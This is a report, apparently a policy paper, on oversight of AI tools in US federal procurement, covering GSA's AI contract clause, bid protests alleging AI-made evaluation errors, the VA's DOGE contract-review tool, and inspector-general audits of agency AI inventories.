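There may be a good reason the system keeps no reports. It can't leak them later, and evaluators may still copy useful text into their own worksheets. The command could also argue that the evaluators' signed findings are the official record and the AI text is only a rough note.

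That argument is weak when the tool suggests strengths and weaknesses. If Northfield's evaluator had accepted the false finding, a reviewer without the AI output could not have told whether the tool or the evaluator made the mistake. The office also could not have found out whether the tool had made the same mistake with other bidders.

Burr & Forman calls the command's disclosure a step in the right direction and suggests that losing bidders ask pointed questions about AI in their debriefings, the meetings or letters in which officials explain an award. Officials who kept no records may be able to answer few of those questions. Disclosure also lets bidders put important commitments where software is likely to find them.

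A record of an AI tool's output is more useful than a disclosure that the office used the tool, because the office can still disclose its use later but can't recover output it didn't keep. The office can also protect confidentiality by copying the log into the restricted contract file and telling the vendor to delete its own copy.

### What the vendor has to agree to

An office controls its own staff and files, but a commercial vendor usually controls the model, so most of the safeguards need some cooperation from the vendor.

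| Control | What the office can do alone | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Save prompts, outputs and reviewers' decisions | The exact model version and the passages the system retrieved |
| Access limits | Decide which employees may open which bids | Limits on the vendor's own staff, and no training on the bids |
| Testing | Prepare old proposals and expected findings | Permission and a way to run automated tests on the live system |
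| Drift monitoring | Repeat the same tests | Notice of changes made between tests |
| Return to an earlier model | Choose when to switch back | Continued access to that model |
| Manual work | Leave time for it in the schedule | Nothing, if evaluators have the proposals outside the tool |

An office would need less consent if it ran its own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The model would change only when the office changed it, but the office would need people who could run and secure it.

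Roe and Turnipseed recommend minimum contract terms for commercial tools that would require the vendor to disclose versions, control changes to the model and prompts, keep logs for audits, report drift, test for attacks, and support independent government assessments. A small office may have too little bargaining power to get all these terms, so standard government terms could help.

### The General Services Administration's clause

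GSA issued contract terms for AI ahead of formal rulemaking, in clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. The clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from the published regulation. Under GSA's memo RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use a deviation immediately, must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, and may choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA added the AI clause to the memo in late September 2026, with an effective date of 19 October.

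The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agentic systems (which carry out tasks in several steps) and document tools among the products covered. The clause does not apply if the contractor uses the LLM only in its internal systems. It overrides conflicting terms of service, which should help an office whose vendor's standard licence restricts testing.

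The clause would normally cover a bid-summary tool bought through GSA. It would not cover a tool that the office built itself or bought under another agency's contract that lacks the clause, or a price checker that contains no language model. The clause sets requirements for the vendor but does not specify how evaluators may use the product.

**Notice of changes.** The vendor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards, or reduces performance or truthfulness. Zava notes that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change. The notice must explain the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm it found. A change that the vendor considers an improvement might not require notice, even if it makes the tool suggest twice as many weaknesses.

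**Testing.** The government may run its own automated tests on the version of the system its users have, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the means. GSA lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as possible subjects. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the last phrase unclear. The government may also test for other factors it chooses, so an acquisition office could measure how often a tool invents or misses weaknesses.

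**Suspension.** Will reported that the government may suspend use of the LLM "at any time". An office could tell its evaluators to stop using the software even without this wording, but the wording makes it harder for a vendor to argue that a suspension broke the contract.

GSA's June draft gave the government ownership of its data and barred vendors from using it to train models or for commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. The final clause lets hosting, support and security companies see government data only as far as the contract requires. It also defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works. A vendor might otherwise infer from a surge in questions about icebreakers that an agency was about to buy some.

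When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything custom-built for the government, including fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups, unless instructed otherwise in writing. An office should export its logs first, because the deletion could destroy evidence the office needs for a protest.

For agentic systems, the vendor must also provide a summary of the actions, sources and human access that the system recorded. GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it could still show that page 112 never reached the model. The vendor only has to summarise what the system already records, and a simple summarising tool may not count as agentic. Even a complete summary would not contain the evaluator's reasons, so the office still needs its own log.

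### What vendors objected to

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026 and extended the comment period to 3 April at industry's request, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The draft applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, doubted that the terms were practical or enforceable. It warned that unnecessary burdens could drive companies away and leave the government "less, not more, secure".

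GSA's second draft, in June, narrowed the clause to contracts in which an LLM would process government data, as PilieroMazza explains. GSA also dropped a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft added protection for trade secrets, a cap on what contractors would owe for decommissioning a system, and a requirement to give them written notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause.

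The next dispute was over companies that sell products built on someone else's model. The June draft set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that contractors still had to ensure compliance by AI companies that might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

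*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes the more than 75 comments that followed. Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected from the model publisher's position, because the publisher of an open model may never receive government data. The Coalition added that contractors can't force model providers to disclose as many intermediate steps as GSA wanted.

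In the final clause, GSA removed the four roles and applied the requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data. Prime contractors must use "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors. GSA also exempted fully open models and open-source components, but not models that publish only their weights, from the flow-down of its foreign-control requirements. It removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters had opposed.

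GSA made some terms stricter in the final version than in the June draft. The final version drops a limit that allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problems. It also expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, although the draft had exempted AI embedded in common commercial products.

The vendors' argument about control is persuasive for changes inside a model, since a reseller can't report a change it doesn't know about, but much less so for records. A company that builds a bid-review tool chooses which passages to send to the model and can log that choice, even if another company made the model.

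### Approval before a model changes

Roe and Turnipseed propose a "model change clause" that is stronger than GSA's seven-day notice. It would require advance notice and government approval for any change that could materially affect outputs used in acquisition decisions.

Suppose a vendor updates its model on 2 November and discovers on 16 November that the new version misses more information in tables. Under GSA's clause, the vendor could wait until 23 November to tell the agency, after evaluators had used the weaker version for three weeks. Under the HAAF, the office would have heard about the update before 2 November and could have refused it.

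GSA comes closer to the HAAF when a vendor discontinues or replaces a model. The vendor must then use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement, the vendor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

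Fifteen days is enough only if an office already has a set of old proposals and agreed answers to test against. The office should also keep the test software under its own control. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to close its Evals testing service on 30 November, the same day Anthropic's model was due to be retired.

An acquisition office could ask the vendor to keep the approved version available for the office's own use until the board has tested the replacement, or preferably until the current competition ends. This wouldn't require the vendor to hold back the update for everyone, which a vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to do for one office. If the vendor can't promise to keep the approved version available, evaluators should be ready to finish the evaluation by hand. An office without the staff to do this would be better off using the tool for market research, where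 a change of model halfway through is easier to correct.

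## What bid protests and lawsuits have shown

A company that loses a federal competition can protest to GAO or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. Either way, it has to show that the agency made a mistake and that the mistake mattered. The second requirement is called competitive prejudice. At GAO, the company must show that it would have had a "substantial chance" of winning without the mistake.

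In July 2026, Timm wrote that no protest about AI in bid evaluation had reached a decision on the merits. A lawsuit filed late that month could produce such a decision, but the court did not appear to have ruled as of early December.

### The White Sands contract

In May 2025, the Army invited bids for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the military tests missiles, drones and other systems. Three companies bid. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) explains how the Army chose the incumbent, Southwest Range Services, over TRAX, whose bid was about $29.4 million cheaper.

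| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding: one significant strength, two strengths | Outstanding: two significant strengths, four strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Good: two strengths, one weakness | Outstanding: three significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |

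The first two rows below price made up "mission capability", the most important factor in the solicitation. The source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's advantage on that factor justified its higher price.

The evaluators assigned TRAX one weakness, which concerned its plan for moving the existing workforce onto the new contract. They criticised TRAX for proposing to mirror the missile range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that mirroring was not its plan for the workforce. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

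GAO still denied the protest on 14 May 2026. The source selection authority had listed the weakness when comparing the bids, but had explained the choice of Southwest Range by citing its strengths, without mentioning the weakness. Continuity of operations also counted for much less than management and staffing. GAO therefore agreed with the Army that the error had not hurt TRAX's chances. Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one.

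TRAX alleges in its lawsuit that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that no evaluator checked, according to Washington Technology. GAO's decision doesn't mention AI. TRAX also argues that removing the weakness could have changed the award, given how much more the Army is paying, and it wants the court to order a new evaluation. The Army declined to comment on the case.

Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that the Army says the source selection authority did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluators did.

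The Army has admitted that the weakness was wrong, but nobody has established that AI produced it. A language model or a tired evaluator could have taken a phrase from one section and attached it to another. TRAX now says the weakness contained "made-up references" to its proposal, but it told GAO that the word did appear elsewhere in the document. That is at least as consistent with a misread passage as with an invented one.

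TRAX may have a stronger argument in its claim that the Army's records do not show whether its rival's strengths were identified by a person or an AI tool. GAO excused the false weakness because the award was based on those strengths. That reasoning would be much less convincing if a tool had drafted them and nobody had checked.

But GAO compared several of the strengths with Southwest Range's proposal. For example, the Army gave the company credit for promising to keep all the current workforce, and TRAX objected that the proposal gave a figure of 97 percent. GAO found that this figure described the start of the company's previous contract, in December 2019, and that the promise to keep everyone appeared on another page. A finding supported by the proposal in this way would probably survive a protest even if AI had written the first draft.

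### What a losing bidder can prove

Salient CRGT made a similar allegation about a cloud services contract at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which was modernising its background check system. Salient said the agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient did not answer this in its next filing, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it on 5 January 2026, according to its decision, *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026). Timm attributes this to a lack of evidence, which is plausible, but the decision shows only that Salient didn't respond.

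The agency's answer left open the possibility that evaluators used AI, because an evaluator who pastes a bid into a chatbot and signs the result is still a human evaluator. The Army's statement about the source selection authority has a similar gap, because that official used findings that other people wrote.

Salient might still have lost the protest even if it had proved that a chatbot mishandled its evaluation. Its bid was about $78 million higher than the winner's and received the lowest rating on two factors. GAO assumed, for the sake of argument, that both ratings should have been the highest possible. Salient would then have matched the winner on quality at a higher price, and the agency had already declined to pay more for another bidder in that position.

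Most bidders would struggle to prove that AI was even involved. Since solicitations rarely disclose its use, National Law Review advises companies to look for clues in their debriefings, such as repeated phrases, generic criticism or ideas that were not in the proposal. It also says that evaluators' notes may contain text that looks like a prompt. A leftover prompt would be good evidence, but the other clues are weak because officials used generic criticism, such as "lacked sufficient detail", long before chatbots existed.

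A bidder who sues may not get more evidence, because the court mainly reviews the administrative record the agency compiled. Midpage's case summary *Sonoran Technology and Professional Services* lists precedents under which the court should rarely add to that record, and only when it needs the additions for a complete understanding. A bidder may therefore have to explain why missing prompts and outputs matter before seeing any of them. If an evaluator used an unapproved chatbot and kept nothing, there may be nothing to add to the record.

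Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, is more optimistic. Rushing told Federal News Network that if TRAX's case survives a motion to dismiss, the company may be able to make the government turn over information about its AI use. Rushing also says that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced, but GAO did not require such proof from the Army or the security agency in either decision.

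But a bidder doesn't always need to show that AI was involved. TRAX got the Army to withdraw the weakness by pointing to its own proposal, and an unsupported finding is an error whether a person or an AI wrote it. Agencies can also lose because they kept poor records. In early 2026, GAO upheld a protest against an $815 million Defense Intelligence Agency order and told the agency to make a new decision with adequate documentation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amentum, SOS Win Protest of General Dynamics Intelligence Award* (2026).

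Another common argument is that evaluators used criteria the solicitation did not state. National Law Review warns that AI tools may introduce such criteria, but GAO allows agencies some discretion. Timm describes a June 2026 decision about the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had paid a 15 percent premium for a bidder that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found a sufficient "nexus" between them and the bidder's plan. By the same logic, an agency might be able to defend a point that an AI tool added to an evaluation if the point was closely related to the published criteria.

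### A contractor's altered accounts

Agencies have the reverse problem when they suspect a contractor used AI to falsify documents. Venergy, a construction management company, was claiming about $4.23 million from the VA for contract delays. During discovery, it handed over audited financial statements that the VA's expert could not reconcile with information the department already had.

Someone at Venergy had hidden parts of the statements behind electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Discovery Fraud Comes at a Price* (2026). If nobody had noticed, the changes would have inflated the claim by more than $1.1 million.

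The evidence that AI was involved is thin. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that Venergy's chief executive mentioned a former employee who was a proponent of the chatbot Grok and had access to the executive's Adobe Acrobat account. The executive did not know whether this person had altered the documents. Putting a white box over a page doesn't require AI, and Inside Government Contracts doesn't mention AI in its account of the case.

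In August 2026, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over civilian agencies' contracts, dismissed Venergy's monetary claim as a sanction. The board found that the company had not contacted the former employee and called its lack of interest "somewhat shocking". It let Venergy continue to challenge the termination of its contract because the altered documents were unrelated to that issue.

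The appeals board could punish deliberate falsification without deciding who did it or with what software. The VA caught the changes because it had other information to compare with the statements, much as TRAX could compare the Army's criticism with its own proposal. According to Washington Technology, Tillipman told Nextgov/FCW that detecting AI-driven fraud otherwise depends on whistleblowers or very obvious mistakes, and will get harder as the tools improve.

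### Whether an independent final decision is enough

Tillipman argues that an agency may be able to show what an AI tool produced but not why its output reflects reasoned judgment. Tillipman bases this argument on the rational-connection test in *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case.

A long AI-written record can look strong even if no official has decided which differences between the bids matter. Tillipman fears that the agency's lawyers will have to work out the reasons after someone sues, to defend a result that nobody in the agency ever understood.

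Case law supports the reply that officials have always relied on their staff. In *ATSC Aviation* (2019), the Court of Federal Claims said that the source selection authority does not need to repeat the evaluators' analysis or document every detail. Under earlier decisions, the official may adopt the evaluators' work but must add an independent rationale, and cannot simply "parrot back" the bidders' strengths and weaknesses. Arguably, the same standard should be enough when software writes the summaries instead of people.

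Tillipman partly agrees. An official could reduce the problem by personally documenting the tradeoff and tying it to the solicitation's criteria, but Tillipman doubts that officials under time pressure will do so.

The White Sands award suggests another limit to the reply. The source selection authority explained why Southwest Range was worth the extra money, and GAO accepted the explanation. But deciding what a strength is worth doesn't confirm that it exists. An official can independently conclude that keeping the whole workforce justifies a higher price without knowing whether the bidder promised to keep it.

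The official depends on the evaluators for those facts. An evaluator who has read the relevant pages can defend an AI-drafted finding as well as a handwritten one. If the evaluator only tidied the wording, the official's independent decision rests on a finding nobody has checked. The traditional practice of relying on staff therefore supports using AI drafts only when the staff have done the underlying work.

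Tillipman would require a tool's outputs to give readable reasons, follow the solicitation's criteria, and link conclusions to the proposals. Evaluators would also need to be able to question or reject the outputs, not just do "cosmetic editing". The links to the proposals probably matter most. Tillipman's concern about opaque commercial software is much more serious for a tool that rates bids than for one that drafts findings with accurate page references.

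Courts have started addressing similar questions outside procurement. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* discusses the *Learned Societies* ruling and accuses DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, of rubber-stamping a language model's output. It warns agencies against treating one as an authority in its own right. The ruling may encourage bidders, but TRAX still has to show that the Army's evaluators used AI at all.

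### Missing labels in the public inventories

Bidders would have an easier time if agencies' public inventories showed which evaluation tools had serious effects. Timm found more than 50 relevant civilian entries, but agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. That entry, a VA system for deciding claims and financial matters, does not sound like a tool for evaluating bids.

Labelling an AI use high-impact triggers OMB's minimum safeguards. The VA says its procurement AI can perform "automated compliance checks" and draft and analyse procurement documents. According to Timm, the VA did not label this use high-impact and had no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training for it.

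Timm thinks agencies are avoiding the high-impact label for their own convenience, and says there is "no doubt" that it applies to evaluating bids with generative AI. OMB's test is less clear, because a contract award may not affect any of the interests the test lists. Some of the 50 entries cover administrative work that would not qualify under any reading of the test. Timm also did the count, and represents contractors in disputes with the government. The count is good evidence that agencies rarely use the label for procurement tools, but weaker evidence that they are breaking the rules.

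Timm also relies on reports by inspectors general, which vary in how much they cover procurement. The VA's inspector general criticised the department for not labelling its VA GPT chatbot high-impact, but the review was about clinical uses. The Agriculture Department's inspector general criticised its department more broadly in May 2026, finding inadequate controls over approved AI uses and warning that poor inventories increased the risk of unapproved ones.

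TRAX and Salient were both bidding for defence contracts, and Timm says defence agencies do not have to report their AI uses, so better civilian inventories would not have helped either company. However, the few solicitations Timm found that warned bidders about AI evaluation all came from the Defense Department.

### Errors that never reach a ruling

Protests would be a poor measure of how often AI tools make mistakes even if every agency disclosed its use of them. A company protests only if it has lost, suspects an error and has enough at stake to justify the legal fees. TRAX and Salient were each competing for more than $400 million. A similar mistake in a $200,000 purchase might never come to light. Nobody knows how many evaluations have used AI without drawing a complaint, so there is no total to compare the protests with.

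Some disputes also end before anyone determines whether the agency made a mistake. Salient first protested in June 2025. The agency promised to re-evaluate both bids and make a new decision, so GAO dismissed the protest the following month without ruling on the original evaluation.

It is equally hard to tell whether an oversight board would have prevented the error at White Sands. If an approved AI tool produced the false weakness, a board could have helped by requiring evaluators to open the cited passage before accepting a finding. If an evaluator used an unapproved chatbot, the board might never have known. If a person misread TRAX's proposal, overseeing AI tools would not have helped, although the same check against the proposal would probably have caught the mistake.

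## Existing oversight bodies: case reports, audits and interviews

Several US agencies already have groups that review their AI tools, and auditors have started checking whether agencies follow the rules. Most of the evidence from these groups and audits covers AI in general, and little comes from acquisition offices. It still gives a fairly good idea of which tools a review body is likely to miss and why.

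### Two bodies at the General Services Administration

GSA reviews its own AI through a senior board and a working committee, which both include people from its acquisition side. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) describes AI tools the agency uses for acquisition, including software that drafts procurement language and summarises market research, and "co-pilots" that look up regulations, check inputs and make recommendations to contracting officers.

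The senior body is the Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board. GSA's deputy administrator chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer, who is also the chief data officer, is co-chair. The board has seats for another 20 senior positions, including the chief acquisition officer, the general counsel, and the heads of privacy, information security and small business programs. OMB requires agencies to include procurement officials only when relevant, but GSA gave its acquisition chief a regular seat.

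The committee has members from ten offices, including IT, legal, civil rights and the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing arm. Its job is to review every request to use AI. GSA (2025) set out the procedure in a November directive, which calls what appears to be the same committee the "AI Safety Team".

Someone who wanted to introduce a tool for drafting evaluation findings would need to find an executive sponsor and register the tool with the team. The team would assess the risks and record its decision and reasons. If staff intended to use the tool for real work, the Chief AI Officer would also have to approve it. The EDGE Board would make the final decision only if the tool was high-impact.

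GSA's chief acquisition officer may therefore never see a bid-evaluation tool that colleagues have classified as lower-risk. The Federal Acquisition Service's representative on the committee could still object to it, but may know more about running government-wide contracts than about judging proposals.

GSA also has rules for what happens after approval. Owners must re-register each tool every year, report significant changes, and resubmit a use after a security or privacy incident. If GSA adds AI to software it already has, that software needs a new security authorisation. Employees must tell the team about a tool if they think its owner has not registered it. This rule takes almost no effort and could reveal a chatbot that evaluators have started using without permission, provided someone is willing to report a colleague.

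The EDGE Board and the chief information officer's staff shut down a high-impact tool that breaks the rules by issuing a termination order. Staff then revoke access, secure or destroy the data, and review what went wrong. Automated alerts can trigger an immediate review, but a board with more than 20 seats is a slow way to stop a tool in the middle of a competition. An evaluation team would still need an emergency stop that one person could use.

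The Chief AI Officer has a lot of influence over both bodies. This officer co-chairs the board, chairs the committee, promotes AI across the agency, and can waive safeguards in coordination with other officials. The officer or a designee also carries out the independent evaluation before GSA uses a high-impact tool, and the officer's data office runs the platform on which GSA develops and tests AI. This arrangement probably speeds up decisions, but a losing bidder could reasonably question the evaluation's independence. GSA could address that concern by choosing evaluators who do not report to the Chief AI Officer.

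Auditors are further removed, since GSA's directive applies to its inspector general's office only where that is compatible with the office's independence. GSA (2026) kept this limit when it revised the directive in March. GSA's *SI governance*, a web page updated in October, now calls the two bodies the "SI Governance Board" and the "SI Oversight Committee", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Their basic duties appear unchanged.

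GSA had issued no waivers when it published its plan in September 2025. That could mean that its high-impact tools met every requirement, or that GSA labeled very few tools high-impact. The plan describes who sits on each body and what powers it has, but doesn't count approvals, refusals or delays, so anyone who wants to copy GSA's arrangements can't tell whether the committee often refuses approval.

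### The contract-review tool at Veterans Affairs

The VA used AI very differently in March 2025, to look for contracts to cancel. ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the tool's code and a list of the contracts it had flagged. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no background in government or health care, started work on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day, with help from AI. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia thought this was far too little time to review 90,000 VA contracts by hand.

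The tool read roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled the contract "munchable" if the work seemed inessential. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. When a contract contained several dollar amounts, the tool sometimes extracted the wrong one.

The instructions were also poor. Lavingia told the tool to spare work that directly supported patient care but did not explain how the VA operates or which services the law requires. The tool then flagged a core part of the VA's procurement system. In a separate article on the instructions, ProPublica reported that the tool had also marked a contract for internet service as unnecessary. The half-dozen AI and procurement experts who examined the code for ProPublica all considered it flawed.

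A few simple checks would have exposed most of these problems. Comparing even 20 results with the correct contract values in public databases would probably have revealed the $34 million error. A contracting specialist could have warned that the first few pages of a contract often contain only a sparse summary of the work, and a hospital manager could have pointed out that doctors need the internet. ProPublica's account mentions no such test or consultation before Lavingia ran the tool.

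The VA says that people made the decisions. Its press secretary told ProPublica that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each cancellation several times. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review, that VA staff corrected the errors, and that nobody should simply run the code and follow its results. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* reports that, when the department announced the 585 cancellations, it said the employees responsible for a contract could stop its cancellation if they thought it would harm veterans. Some of those cancellations may predate the tool.

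The usefulness of those reviews depends on how much time people had. VA employees told ProPublica that in DOGE's earlier rounds of cancellations, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. One email limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Many employees couldn't see who made the final decision.

ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list had been cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a VA research project. Officials might have chosen some of the same contracts without the tool, so the overlap does not prove that it caused the cancellations.

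Government Executive reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general in June 2025 to examine the cancellations and AI's role in them. The inspector general published a review in September 2026. Mordowanec (2026) reported in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions the review covered. The other 1,775 were either reinstated or never terminated. The 2,210 figure is close to the number of contracts on Lavingia's list, but the two groups may differ because one contract can include several contract actions.

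The terminated work was worth about $1.1 billion, although the department had originally reported $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). Lavingia's tool also inflated contract values, but that doesn't show that it caused this gap.

*VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the reviews were rushed but generally met the requirements for ending contracts. Those requirements let the government end a contract because doing so is in its interest, so an office can comply with them and still rely on a bad list. An oversight board therefore needs to ask whether there will be reviewers and how long they will have.

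A board could have asked for all the missing checks, but the VA might not have consulted it. Lavingia was working to a presidential deadline and had copies of the contracts on a laptop. A board that waits for people to submit requests can do little about a tool built in two days without asking. The VA had a better chance to intervene when Lavingia used the AI models, because he reached them through the department. It could have required approval before anyone used them to judge thousands of contracts.

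### The Agriculture Department's missing approvals

Agencies can meet many of their formal duties on AI while leaving individual tools unchecked. The Agriculture Department's inspector general documented this in USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), based on work from July 2025 to March 2026. The inspectors compared the department's progress with seven of OMB's requirements:

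| Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses each year | Yes |
| Update internal policies to cover AI | No |
| Write a policy on generative AI | No |
| Apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI | No |

The department could meet the first four by appointing someone and issuing some documents from headquarters, but the last three would have changed what employees could do with particular tools.

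The inspectors also looked at all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. Of these, 73 had no authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risks. Two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors then picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and found that the chief information officer's staff had not done or documented the required reviews. The eight were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 82 were high-impact.

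USDA OIG blamed the department for prioritising the introduction of AI over security and governance. It warned of data breaches and damage to the department's reputation but did not report that either had happened. A missing authorisation is also weak evidence about whether a tool gives correct answers. A fully secured bid-summary tool could still leave out half of a proposal.

The department accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to use OMB's impact assessment template for every AI use by the end of September 2026, and to update its policies and check existing systems for newly added AI by the end of December. It also planned to have a checklist for all IT purchases in place by June, with the Chief AI Officer or a delegate approving or denying each submission. The checklist should catch AI that the department buys, but not free chatbots that employees use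 without a purchase.

### Tools missing from the list

The inspectors marked the Agriculture Department as meeting the inventory requirement because it had published an inventory. But they couldn't verify that the inventory was complete, because the department relied on the owners of AI tools to report their tools once a year. If an owner forgets to report a tool, or does not realise that it contains AI, the inventory will omit it and headquarters may not notice.

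In an earlier review of 20 agencies' AI inventories, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

An annual list also goes out of date quickly. GAO counted 571 reported AI uses across 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. If the growth was real, a board working from a year-old inventory would miss many tools. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, which would mean the earlier inventories were already incomplete.

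In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had omitted from its AI inventory several tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the listed uses had no information about how they would benefit the agency. The IRS had several groups that oversaw individual AI uses, but none managed its AI investments as a whole. An acquisition office could have the same problem if its board, the agency's AI board and the IT department each assumed that someone else was keeping the full list.

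The VA's health service gave clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper oversight, according to FedScoop's report on an inspector general's study conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks, and that its AI leaders had not coordinated with the patient-safety office. Acquisition offices could easily repeat the mistake of not consulting their own experts, for example by approving a drafting tool without asking the lawyers who defend protests.

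### Too few experts

Involving technical experts in AI purchases is harder when an agency has very few of them. For its April 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, and interviewed officials at five. Officials at all five said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. GAO did not choose the 13 purchases at random, so they are not evidence of how common the problem is across government, but the five agencies included some of the most experienced buyers of AI.

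The shortage affected ordinary acquisition work. VA officials buying AI to help process benefits claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. Officials buying a system to detect unusual network activity reported delays and trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists. An oversight board would probably need the same specialists, so creating one without hiring more of them could slow the purchases the board is supposed to improve.

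Some programs have brought the professions together. Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find possible targets in images, built what officials described as a web of teams that included software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers. Its early contracts lacked the requirements officials needed to hold vendors to account, but later contracts were more specific. The program also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. These changes seem sensible, but GAO relied on officials' accounts and did not compare Maven with a similar program that lacked such teams.

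Agencies also lose what their experts have learned when no one records it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used AI to assess storm and disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials told the vendor that the model had difficulty telling types of homes apart, but kept no record of this for other staff. The agency later decided to use the vendor for another 12 months. The VA retired a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not add enough to justify its cost. Officials did not write down the lessons, even though the VA had other AI projects on suicide prevention.

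None of the four agencies that GAO told to collect such lessons had a policy requiring it. All four agreed to change this, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. An acquisition office can start collecting lessons without waiting for its department. If one evaluator discovers that a tool misreads tables, a two-line note in a shared file could warn the next team before it uses the tool in a competition.

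### How free and cheap tools avoid review

The clearest examples of AI getting past a review process come from city governments. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees from seven cities about how their governments acquire AI. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and took place between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers also read the cities' policies and procurement handbooks. Most of the employees worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few specialised in procurement or managing vendors.

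City purchasing rules generally treat price as a measure of risk. Below a certain price, which varies by city, employees can buy things with a government card at their own discretion. A director of procurement told the researchers that these limits help the city "triage risk" by dollar value. This works reasonably well for office chairs, but a free chatbot can handle confidential information or influence an important decision, and one city paid only $5 for a generative AI pilot.

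| Route into the city | What it can avoid | How some cities deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Free online service | Competition and contract negotiations | Review AI separately, whatever it costs |
| Small purchase on a government card | The procurement department, and sometimes IT | Make employees ask IT before buying any software |
| Donation | Competition and, in some cities, a negotiated contract | Require a contract and a written scope of work even for gifts |
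| Another government's existing contract | A new competition and often new terms | Review the AI before joining the contract |

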